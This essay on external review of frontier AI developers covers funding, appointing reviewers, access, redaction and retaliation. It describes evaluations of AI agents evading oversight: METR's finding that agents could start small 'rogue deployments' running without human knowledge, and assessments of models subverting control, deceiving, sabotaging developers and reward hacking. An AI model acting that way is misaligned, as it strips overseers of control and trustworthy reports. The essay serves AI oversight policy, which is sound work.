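The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Most of the fall was in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern, because the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it issued a closure warning or cut off the plant's utilities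 over 70 percent of the time.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not say how much each one contributed. They have weaker evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, since the pollution levels auditors reported rose sharply when it began. They also warn that the results might fade after two years, for example if re-checkers began to collude with auditors. Gujarat's regulator was persuaded to approve random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 and put them into practice in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that supported the research.

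### What carries over to AI

The most useful result for AI is that the same firms became more honest when their terms changed. This suggests that today's evaluators could produce more trustworthy reports if someone other than the developer hired and paid them. A flat fee would also suit AI reviews, as long as it covers the real cost of the work and the payer sets it before anyone knows the result.

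Random assignment is harder because only a handful of organisations could carry out an embedded review of a leading AI developer, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Each organisation would soon be assigned to the same developer again, so the developer could try to stay on good terms with all of them. A new reviewer also needs time to learn how a company trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues foresaw this problem in complex fields such as financial auditing, and suggested assignments of longer than a year. An outside body could appoint an embedded reviewer for a single term of perhaps two years. Because the term could not be renewed, the reviewer would have less reason to please the developer.

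Re-checks work best when there is a right answer. The engineers in Gujarat sampled the same pollutants at the same outlets as the auditors, with the same technology. But two competent AI reviewers can honestly differ several-fold on the chance that a model would sabotage its developer, and paying for accuracy would then reward whoever agreed with the re-checker. A second team could still check parts of a review by rerunning a sample of the tests or confirming that the reviewer examined the records it relied on. This would catch invented results and skipped work, which were the main problem in Gujarat. It would be less effective against a reviewer who ran every test properly but had chosen easy ones.

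The fall in pollution may not carry over at all, because it depended on a regulator that punished bad results.

### Where the money can come from

Direct fees are the simplest arrangement, and Apollo Research and Irregular both sell their work to developers. A developer that pays in advance cannot withhold the fee after a bad result. Credit rating agencies agreed to upfront payment in a 2008 settlement with New York's attorney general. But upfront payment protects only the current fee, and the reviewer may worry more about losing the next contract.

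Free access and computing credits, such as the free tokens given to METR, give the developer leverage because it can reduce them without a public announcement. Rules on independence often miss this kind of support. Uuk (2026) complained in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, that draft EU rules covered contracts with developers but omitted computing access and research funding. A law can at least require the developer to give access to the model under review.

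Philanthropy pays for much of METR's work and for AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to campaign for external audits. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, who Brundage told The Decoder "know where the bodies are buried". These donors are unlikely to be acting on their employers' behalf, but they may well own shares in the companies. The bigger difficulty is that philanthropic money, according to Tech Policy Press, is too unpredictable and too small to support the field as it grows.

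A pooled levy collects money from all the developers and pays reviewers from the common fund. AI has no compulsory pool yet, but other industries do. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees that fund the government's review of their products. Listed companies pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees their auditors, and face legal action if they refuse. Voluntary funds protect reviewers less well, even when carefully designed. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta funds it through a trust that initially received $130 million. Meta cannot take the money back, and separate trustees must agree before a board member's contract ends, but the board still needs Meta to top up the trust periodically.

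Public funding means developers do not pay the reviewers. The EU pays the outside experts on its AI Act scientific panel under European Commission rules. The weakness of this approach is limited capacity. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin in August 2026 (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded laboratory that would evaluate models and could compete with industry for staff, which ordinary government offices struggle to do.

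### One reviewer's income under a pool

A hypothetical reviewer earns $10 million a year. Developer A pays it $6 million in fees, developers B and C pay $1 million each, and foundations give the remaining $2 million. The three developers then replace their fees with a pool that pays the reviewer the same $8 million. A contributes half of the pool because it is the largest company.

| System | Reviewer's income that comes from A | Loss if A wants to stop paying |
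|---|---|---|
| Direct fees | $6 million (60 percent) | $6 million |
| Voluntary pool | $4 million (40 percent) | $4 million, if the pool cuts every reviewer equally |
| Compulsory pool | $4 million (40 percent) | Nothing |

The share that comes from A falls only from 60 to 40 percent, which would still concern an accountant, but A's leverage falls much further. When A pays reviewers directly, it can punish this one alone and hire a gentler one with the same money. If A leaves a voluntary pool, it hurts every reviewer equally, including the ones it likes. Under a compulsory pool, A has to keep paying however much it dislikes the report. A rule that only capped the share of a reviewer's income from one developer would miss most of this difference.

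The calculation assumes developers have no say in how the pool spends its money. If A could influence which reviewer gets which assignment, it would regain most of the leverage it had lost.

### Who picks the reviewer

Developers choose their own reviewers in nearly all current arrangements. This lets a review start quickly, with people who already know the company's systems, but it also lets the developer look for reviewers it expects to be favorable.

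An approved list of reviewers sets a minimum standard. California's new law takes this approach with independent verification organisations (IVOs), though it does not require developers to use one. The Illinois law on annual audits also sets a minimum by requiring auditors to be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. Lists keep out unqualified and obviously compromised reviewers, but the clients of government-approved rating agencies and Gujarat's certified auditors could still choose the most accommodating one on the list.

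Rotation limits how long a reviewer and a developer have to grow comfortable with each other. Britain requires it for the auditors of listed companies. On its own it does little about shopping, since a developer that must replace its reviewer every three years can shop for a favorable one each time. Gujarat had the same three-year limit before the experiment. Rotation helps more when an outsider picks the replacement, whether by lot or by judgement. A pure lottery could send a biosecurity specialist to examine a company's code monitoring, so Kalkar and colleagues would first narrow the field to reviewers with the right skills. The developer could challenge the choice by documenting a conflict or a gap in the reviewer's qualifications, but could not propose a replacement.

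A regulator can also appoint the reviewer and have the company pay. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an expert review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer itself, at the firm's expense. This may be enough to remove most of the firm's leverage, because the firm can't choose or replace the reviewer it pays. The Gujarat experiment can't show whether changing appointment alone is enough, because it changed payment and appointment together.

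### Evaluators appointed under the EU AI Act

EU law lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose AI models. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the AI Office may conduct these evaluations when it has too little information to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate risks on a European scale.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission call for applications, keep a standing list and appoint experts from it without a further competition. The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. A developer may object to an expert, but only the Commission can end the appointment, and the objection must "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the legal criteria.

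The experts can receive every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the experts do with the model. Otherwise, the developer could watch the tests and adjust the model to do well on them. Plants in Gujarat had a similar opportunity because they knew the audit dates in advance and could run their pollution controls harder on those days.

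The rules on independence are looser. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a developer, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. Uuk pointed out that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked in the drug industry in the previous three years. He did not want to copy that at once because there are so few AI evaluators. He proposed letting experts come straight from developers until August 2028, with stricter rules after that, and banning them from joining a developer for 12 months after their appointment. The Commission's final rules require a declaration of interests, which Uuk had found missing from the draft, but do not limit the jobs experts can take later.

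The system is still new. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Because the unit is so small, the AI Office will probably depend on outside experts for much of the technical work, so gaps in the rules for these experts could matter a good deal.

### Three proposals

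In July 2025 Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in Tech Policy Press. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They used spending figures of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, in the same range as the average audit fee of a large American company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the initial money, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose, pay and rotate the assessors. Having a nonprofit in charge would also ease antitrust concerns about rivals pooling resources.

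Tying contributions to capital spending lets the fund grow with the industry, but a developer that rents its computing power would owe much less than one that builds its own data centres. The larger weakness is that the scheme is voluntary, so a company could join while its reviews were favourable and leave if they turned unfavourable.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect a fee from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Assignment is the strongest part of this plan because it keeps developers from shopping for a favorable auditor. As with the Assessment Fund, the drawback of an opt-in fee is that the developers with the most to hide have the least reason to join.

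Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory. Under their plan for licensed IVOs, one body would decide who qualifies, and a separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees and assign the work. IVOs would bid by submitting evaluation plans. The administrator would compare prices only among bids that were good enough, and would pay when the IVO reached agreed milestones. It would not need to see the findings, so it could not reward or punish an IVO for them. IVOs would get nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use.

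This is the closest of the three to what worked in Gujarat, though it leaves out accuracy pay. That seems wise until evaluators can agree on what an accurate answer is. It is also the hardest to set up because it needs legislation and several institutions that do not exist yet. The laws and bills that Kalkar and colleagues list mostly start with licensing. Connecticut will pilot up to five IVOs, and a federal bill introduced in July 2026 would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. Licensing alone would let the developer choose among licensed IVOs, so lawmakers would also have to say who assigns them.

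### Cost, politics and the race to be lenient

Cost is the weakest objection. The Gujarat reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced roughly $7,300 in benefits, although Duflo and colleagues stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions. Nobody can produce a comparable estimate for AI, where the benefit would be avoiding rare and possibly enormous harms. But a contribution of 0.05 percent of capital spending is only 50 cents per $1,000. A flat fee would burden smaller developers much more, which is why Kalkar and colleagues suggest a sliding scale. Skilled people's time may limit review more than money does, because the developer's engineers have to help each newly assigned reviewer learn how things work.

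Political control is a more serious worry. Whoever runs a central fund can withhold money from a reviewer or assign it only trivial work, and a government might do this to protect a favoured company or punish a disfavoured one. The Federation of American Scientists, which proposes a federal clearinghouse, itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. It would therefore have private auditors do the evaluations and the government oversee the auditors. Kalkar and colleagues go further and would have a non-governmental body do the licensing, much as one already accredits American engineering degrees. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would oversee the assignments.

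None of this removes politics completely. Kalkar and colleagues want a public body to approve the fund's budget, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for the PCAOB, and that body could put pressure on the fund by limiting its money. Mixed funding offers some protection. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers, so neither can cut off all of its funding alone. It also keeps the committees that judge its research separate from both sponsors.

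Finally, licensed IVOs might compete to be lenient. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, argues in its *Congressional Briefing* that a well-designed market would reward rigour, because businesses that use AI depend on assessments they can trust. This is plausible, since an insurer that covers an AI system loses money if the assessment was wrong, and Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat. But that reward did not keep auditors honest under the old system, because the plants were still buying the audits.

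The more a pass is worth, the harder developers will also look for an IVO likely to give them one. In Connecticut, a company that an IVO has verified can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. Ohio's bill would let each IVO decide which risks to assess, so an IVO could attract clients by leaving out risks they would rather not have examined. Kalkar and colleagues would counter this by inspecting a random sample of each IVO's evaluations, along with the high-stakes ones, and giving more work to the IVOs that did well. Fear of lawsuits might also keep IVOs careful, but a federal discussion draft of June 2026 would protect licensed IVOs from being sued except for wilful misconduct. An IVO that gave a careless pass would then face little penalty unless the licensing authority was prepared to revoke its licence.

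## Writing the agreement: access, publication rights and protection from retaliation

Even when an outside body appoints and pays the reviewer, the developer controls access because it owns the models, the records and the building. A reviewer without legal powers sees only what the developer has agreed to show. The best time to negotiate the terms is before the work starts, while the developer still wants to announce the reviewer's name.

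Two recent arrangements are unusually well documented. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones but could not make them highly robust against the companies' defences.

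The other arrangement is a pilot that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's pilot

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Two months later, the four organisations got narrower access, which varied between them.

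Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in a task (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

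METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for successful outputs. It has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be very useful, but a review read mainly by the developer's staff is barely external.

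The pilot drew criticism straight away. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access was very narrow. Von Arx said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz was glad the pilot happened at all, since nobody had forced OpenAI to run it. But he noticed that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which looked to him like a retreat.

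OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Security is another argument for starting small, because each outsider with access to unreleased models adds a way someone could steal them.

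Still, Altman did not promise a gradual start, and the critics are right under the ordinary meaning of "employee-like". The pilot could later grow into what he described, but until then the details of the agreements matter more than the label.

### Scope, and who may change it

Negotiations begin with the questions the review will answer. If the agreement defines the scope only as "selected models", the developer can decide later which models to include.

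Apollo ran into this problem within three weeks. It had announced that its team would assess models throughout training, evaluation and internal deployment. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

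OpenAI and Apollo could disagree in good faith about the wording OpenAI published. OpenAI promised Apollo access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" (saved copies of a model from different points in training) for the first of two stages. The plural "models" supports Apollo because it suggests more than one model. But it is unclear from "selected" who chooses them, and OpenAI may regard the narrow assignment as only the first stage.

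Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had already proposed preventing such disputes by building each review around the developer's own safety claims, which the reviewer then tries to verify or falsify. One claim in Apollo's OpenAI pilot is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A reviewer could not verify that with access to only one part of one model's training, so the parties can work out from the claim how much access the reviewer needs.

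A strong agreement would list each claim with the evidence needed to test it, and would require both sides to approve any change to the list. The reviewer would publish the original list. If the developer later withheld the evidence for a claim, the reviewer would report that claim as unverified, so the developer could not quietly drop it.

### Models, records and staff

Reviewers used to get access mainly to finished models shortly before release. In 2025, OpenAI by default offered testers models intended for the public or ready for production, with deeper access when an evaluation required it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks also come from models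 that companies use internally long before releasing them.

The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). That is a good standard for other agreements. A promise of "appropriate model access" is much weaker, because the developer will probably decide what is appropriate.

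Who picks the sample matters most when a reviewer is given access to records. Transluce will see "select" alignment evaluations and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing. Suppose a developer has 100,000 transcripts, and in 50 of them a model sabotages its task. A reviewer who draws 5,000 at random has about a 92 percent chance of getting at least one of the 50. If the developer chooses the 5,000, the reviewer can't calculate that chance, even if everyone acted in good faith, because the sabotage might be in a project that nobody thought to include. The reviewer needs an index of all the records and the right to draw a sample from it.

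Access to staff is the most contested part of the pilot. Apollo's team may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. But employees with bad news are probably the least willing to involve the company. Von Arx argues that such conversations show reviewers what they have missed.

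Apollo also can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Some check makes sense, because an engineer may misremember or know only part of what happened. But OpenAI decides which remarks to confirm. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI declines, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse. A stronger agreement would allow private interviews with any willing employee and let the reviewer publish what two employees separately confirm.

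The developer often also controls which of the reviewer's staff get access. Transluce's embedded staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Those are sensible grounds, but a developer could also use an approval right to keep out a known critic. The developer should have to give the reviewer a written reason for each rejection.

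OpenAI's protocols for the pilot also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but neither would stop a developer from buying the reviewing organisation. Mowshowitz mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's refusal counts in its favour, but an agreement could bar the developer from buying or investing in its reviewer until a year or two after the final report.

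### Following an unexpected lead

A reviewer looking for one problem will sometimes find another. METR's agreement with OpenAI handles this fairly well by letting METR set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it learns more, but only within the chosen training run and the agreed access. If METR traced a problematic behavior to an earlier run, it would presumably need OpenAI's permission to investigate that run.

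Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI declined. That makes refusing awkward for OpenAI, but a slow answer could do as much damage as a refusal in such a short pilot. An agreement could give the developer three working days to respond and treat silence as a refusal, which the reviewer could then publish.

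Developers reasonably worry that an open-ended right to investigate would turn into a search through everything they own, especially as their engineers would have to spend time on each new request. The agreement could limit the right to leads that bear on a claim it already contains, and reserve perhaps a fifth of the project's time for them. It should also name someone at the developer, and someone outside it, whom the reviewer may tell about a danger that can't wait for the report.

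### Who owns the findings

Almost every review needs a non-disclosure agreement, because developers won't show outsiders their unreleased models without one. The danger is in how the agreement defines confidential information.

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). One excerpt defined confidential information to include the tester's own work product and the terms of the contract. Another required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Under a contract with both clauses, OpenAI could stop a tester from publishing an unwelcome result and from telling anyone that the contract was the reason.

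OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo and Irregular all published work after such reviews. OpenAI also deserves some credit for making the clauses public. But the excerpt on approval does not limit OpenAI to those two grounds, so testers had to trust that it would not withhold approval on others.

In medicine, this kind of clause delayed the publication of a drug study by more than two years. In 1987 Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to study the thyroid drug Synthroid for its manufacturer, under a contract that required the company's written consent to publish. She found that Synthroid was equivalent to three rival versions, two of them cheaper generics. A leading medical journal was about to print the study in January 1995 when the company invoked the clause, and Dong withdrew the paper.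 It appeared in April 1997.

A safer definition would cover only information that the developer supplies, not the reviewer's conclusions or the terms of the agreement. Confidentiality should also expire. Another of OpenAI's excerpts ends most obligations after two years, with an exception for trade secrets. That is a good principle, although two years is a long time in AI.

### Correcting errors without handing over the text

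Reviewers make mistakes, and the developer's staff are often the only people who can spot them. The agreement has to let staff check the report for mistakes without giving them control of it.

METR's procedure for the Frontier Risk Report is a useful model. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had a right to approve. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. METR had previously worked under agreements that required it to submit some reports for approval, and it called the change "a meaningful improvement".

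A company with the right to approve a report for "factual accuracy" could use it to block findings it dislikes. For example, it could challenge as inaccurate almost any unwelcome estimate of how likely a model is to sabotage its developer. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, gives an agency up to 30 days to comment on a draft and usually prints the comments in the report. Readers can see the agency's objections, but the auditors decide what their own text says.

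### Limiting redaction

Once the developer loses the power to approve the report, it can influence what the public reads mainly through redaction. The three agreements below differ considerably in how much they let the developer redact.

| Agreement | What the company may have removed | What the reviewer may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Any non-public information about the company | METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk |
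| Apollo Research with OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce with OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on internal-only models | Whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

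Transluce's restriction on internal-only models may be the most serious of these. Transluce will have access to at least one such model but can't publish any findings about it. A developer could use a restriction like this to keep a bad result private for as long as it used the model only internally. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, which is some protection, but the public won't see them. The agreement could have let Transluce publish its conclusions without identifying the model.

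The first way to limit redaction is to list the permitted grounds. A ground as broad as "non-public information" hardly limits anything, because nearly everything an embedded reviewer learns is non-public. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, has a better list. It allows developers to redact their own published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

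Trade secrets will cause the most arguments, since a developer can claim almost any detail of its training as one. The reviewer can often resolve these disputes by being less precise. For example, if the developer objects to publishing that a model made its engineers 2.3 times faster, the report could say "roughly twice as fast", and readers would lose very little.

The second limit is time. The developer might get ten working days to mark the passages it wants removed and give a ground for each. Everything else would stay in. Redactions could also expire after a year unless the developer renews them with a new reason, since much of what would help a competitor now will be common knowledge by then.

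Finally, someone who has read the full text should tell readers whether the missing parts matter. METR did this in the Frontier Risk Report, stating that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. Such a statement is much more useful than unexplained redactions. But METR admits that this judgment was subjective, and that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the report.

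Each redaction should be judged by whether a reader who saw the missing text would reach a different conclusion, or be much more or less confident in the same one. Confidence matters because a developer can leave every conclusion in place and still remove the reasons for believing it. An outsider who does not depend on the developer's goodwill would be better placed to make this judgment than the reviewer, who may soon have to negotiate other redactions with the developer.

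### A date for publication

OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This idea is familiar from software security, where Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

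The same delay makes sense for a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, because publishing it early would help attackers. The delay is much harder to justify for a conclusion such as "the company's monitoring misses a third of serious incidents", because publishing that would help attackers little and the company may not be able to fix the problem in 90 days anyway. If the agreement lets the developer fix every problem before the report appears and sets no deadline, the developer can suppress the report by delaying the repairs.

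The reviewer should publish its conclusions on an early, fixed date and withhold only the technical details that could do harm, for up to 90 days. METR's assessment window for the Frontier Risk Report closed on 16 March 2026, and the report came out about nine weeks later. By then METR already expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months. If the report had come out three months later, the companies would probably have already replaced the models it covered.

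### Who settles a dispute

Under its agreement, Transluce first takes a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the disagreement to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, and it can also raise concerns with the committee directly. This is better than being able to appeal only to the people who made the original decision.

The committee's independence depends partly on the board it belongs to. According to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), nine of the 11 members of the Foundation's board also sit on the board of the for-profit company. One of the two who do not is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who became the committee's chair in 2024, so the committee may be more independent than the board as a whole. The other is Paul Christiano, whose wife works as an outside investigator. If he joined the committee, he would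 have to stay out of any dispute involving her employer.

An outside arbitrator would be more convincing than any committee of the developer's parent company. The two sides could name one at the start, bind that person to confidentiality, and ask for a ruling within ten days. Most disputes would be narrow enough to settle this way, such as whether a paragraph contains a trade secret. Meanwhile, the reviewer could publish the rest of the report with a note that part of it was under dispute.

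### The right to leave quietly

The weakest term in the Frontier Risk Report let each company withdraw silently, for any reason, until the company had approved some of its non-public information for the report. METR prepared the private reports before that approval, so a company could in principle have read METR's assessment of it and then withdrawn.

METR probably had little choice but to let companies withdraw. It was asking rivals to join a voluntary exercise that nobody had tried before, and a company's lawyers would agree much more readily if the company could leave. All four companies named in the report stayed to the end, but readers can't know whether a fifth withdrew, because the terms would have kept its departure secret. If companies with worse results were more likely to leave, the published report would make the industry look safer than it was.

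When a listed American company dismisses its auditor, or the auditor resigns, the company must announce this within four business days and describe any recent disagreements over accounting. The auditor then writes a letter saying whether it agrees with that description. An AI developer could accept the same duty by contract. It could still end the review, but it would have to announce that publicly, and the reviewer could give its own account.

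The reviewer's right to publish also has to survive the end of the agreement. Otherwise a developer that disliked the draft could block the report by canceling the contract. A strong version of this right would let the reviewer publish whatever it had established by the time the agreement ended, subject to the same redaction rules.

### The next invitation

A developer's quietest way to punish a reviewer is not to invite it back, and that can cost the reviewer a lot of work.

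Suppose a reviewer thinks it has a 90 percent chance of another invitation after a mild report and a 50 percent chance after a harsh one. If it always writes mild reports, it can expect nine more reviews. If it writes one harsh report now and mild ones afterwards, it can expect only five, because it has a 50 percent chance of getting one more review plus the nine expected to follow, and otherwise gets no more work from the developer. The reviewer can therefore expect to lose four future reviews by writing one candid but harsh report, even if the developer never threatens it.

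METR has been unusually frank about this pressure. It wrote in the Frontier Risk Report that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant".

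METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful reviewer would drop plenty of poorly supported claims, flattering or not. The high bar for contesting redactions is more worrying, because it affected what evidence readers could see. The comparisons would also have been useful, because governments and customers would like to know which of the four companies monitors its agents best, and few people other than METR could have told them.

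A contract can reduce this pressure. If the developer commits to four reviews at the start, a harsh verdict in the first does not put the next three at risk, though the developer may still consider the verdicts when deciding whether to renew. The agreement can set a minimum level of access for the whole term and allow early termination only for a serious breach, such as a leak. It can also bar the developer from suing over a report that followed the redaction rules. It should not require the reviewer to avoid criticising the company.

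But no contract can make a developer's engineers answer emails promptly, or make the company want the reviewer back. A small nonprofit is unlikely to sue one of the world's richest companies over slow replies, and it would struggle to prove how the delay had harmed it. The fear of losing the next invitation won't fully go away unless someone other than the developer issues the invitations.

### The OpenAI dismissals

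A developer can also retaliate against its own staff, who may be a reviewer's best source. In October 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team who were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The news came less than three weeks after Altman had promised outside evaluators employee-like access.

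OpenAI said the three researchers had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). In a statement on 9 October, it said an internal investigation had confirmed the violations, and it cited a "significant breach of trust". The researchers replied that working with external safety groups was part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

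Both accounts could be true. Someone whose job includes briefing outside evaluators could still share a document that the rules did not allow. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the researchers shared and how clearly OpenAI had explained the limits. A company has to be able to act against leaks, or it could never give evaluators access to its secrets. But the remaining safety staff have seen three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders, and some will be more guarded with the next evaluator.

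The list of approved employees in Apollo's agreement makes clear who may talk to Apollo, but it gives everyone else a good reason to keep quiet. A better rule would protect any employee who answers a reviewer's questions in good faith and within the scope of the review. If the company believed an employee had broken those conditions, it would have to take the case to the arbitrator before dismissing them.

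The company has to make this promise in its own employment policies as well as in its agreement with the reviewer, because an employee usually can't enforce a contract between two other parties. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a grave danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with the authority to deal with it. That list doesn't include outside evaluators, so an employee who takes the same concern to an embedded assessor would need some other protection.

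## Choosing between advice and a power to block

Nearly all external reviews of AI developers let the developer release a model against the reviewer's advice, even if the reviewer has seen every document and can publish freely. When Schuett, Reuel and Carlier wrote *How to design an AI ethics board* in 2023, they knew of only one company ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on users' posts rather than AI models.

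### The case for advice

Under advisory review, whoever releases the model is clearly responsible for the decision. A veto makes responsibility less clear. If something goes wrong, executives can say that the reviewer passed the model, and the reviewer can say that it saw only what the company showed it. Staff may also take less care. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company's own teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to do it.

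Advisers can also be more candid. An adviser who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has learned to hide sabotage can report that estimate. A reviewer whose doubts would automatically stop a launch might wait for stronger evidence, and employees might be warier of talking to someone who could shut down their project. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, avoids some of this problem because it can recommend changes but cannot ground an aircraft, and plaintiffs cannot use its reports in lawsuits for damages.

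Mistakes also do less harm under advisory review, which matters while evaluation methods are so new. Leading labs average about two months between model releases, according to a figure Kalkar and colleagues cite, so a mistaken one-month block would take up half that time. If an adviser makes the same mistake, the developer can explain why it disagrees and proceed.

The last argument is that a veto raises the risk of capture, because the developer has far more at stake in a veto than in advice and will try harder to influence whoever holds it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to approve Boeing's 737 MAX before it could fly, but it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing would have had less reason to influence an adviser, though it could also have ignored the advice.

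### The case for a veto

Companies sometimes ignore advice. In 2022 most of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, advised against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later Axon announced plans to develop such drones for schools, without consulting the board first. Nine of the 11 members resigned, which led Axon to pause the project, but a board can use that kind of pressure only once.

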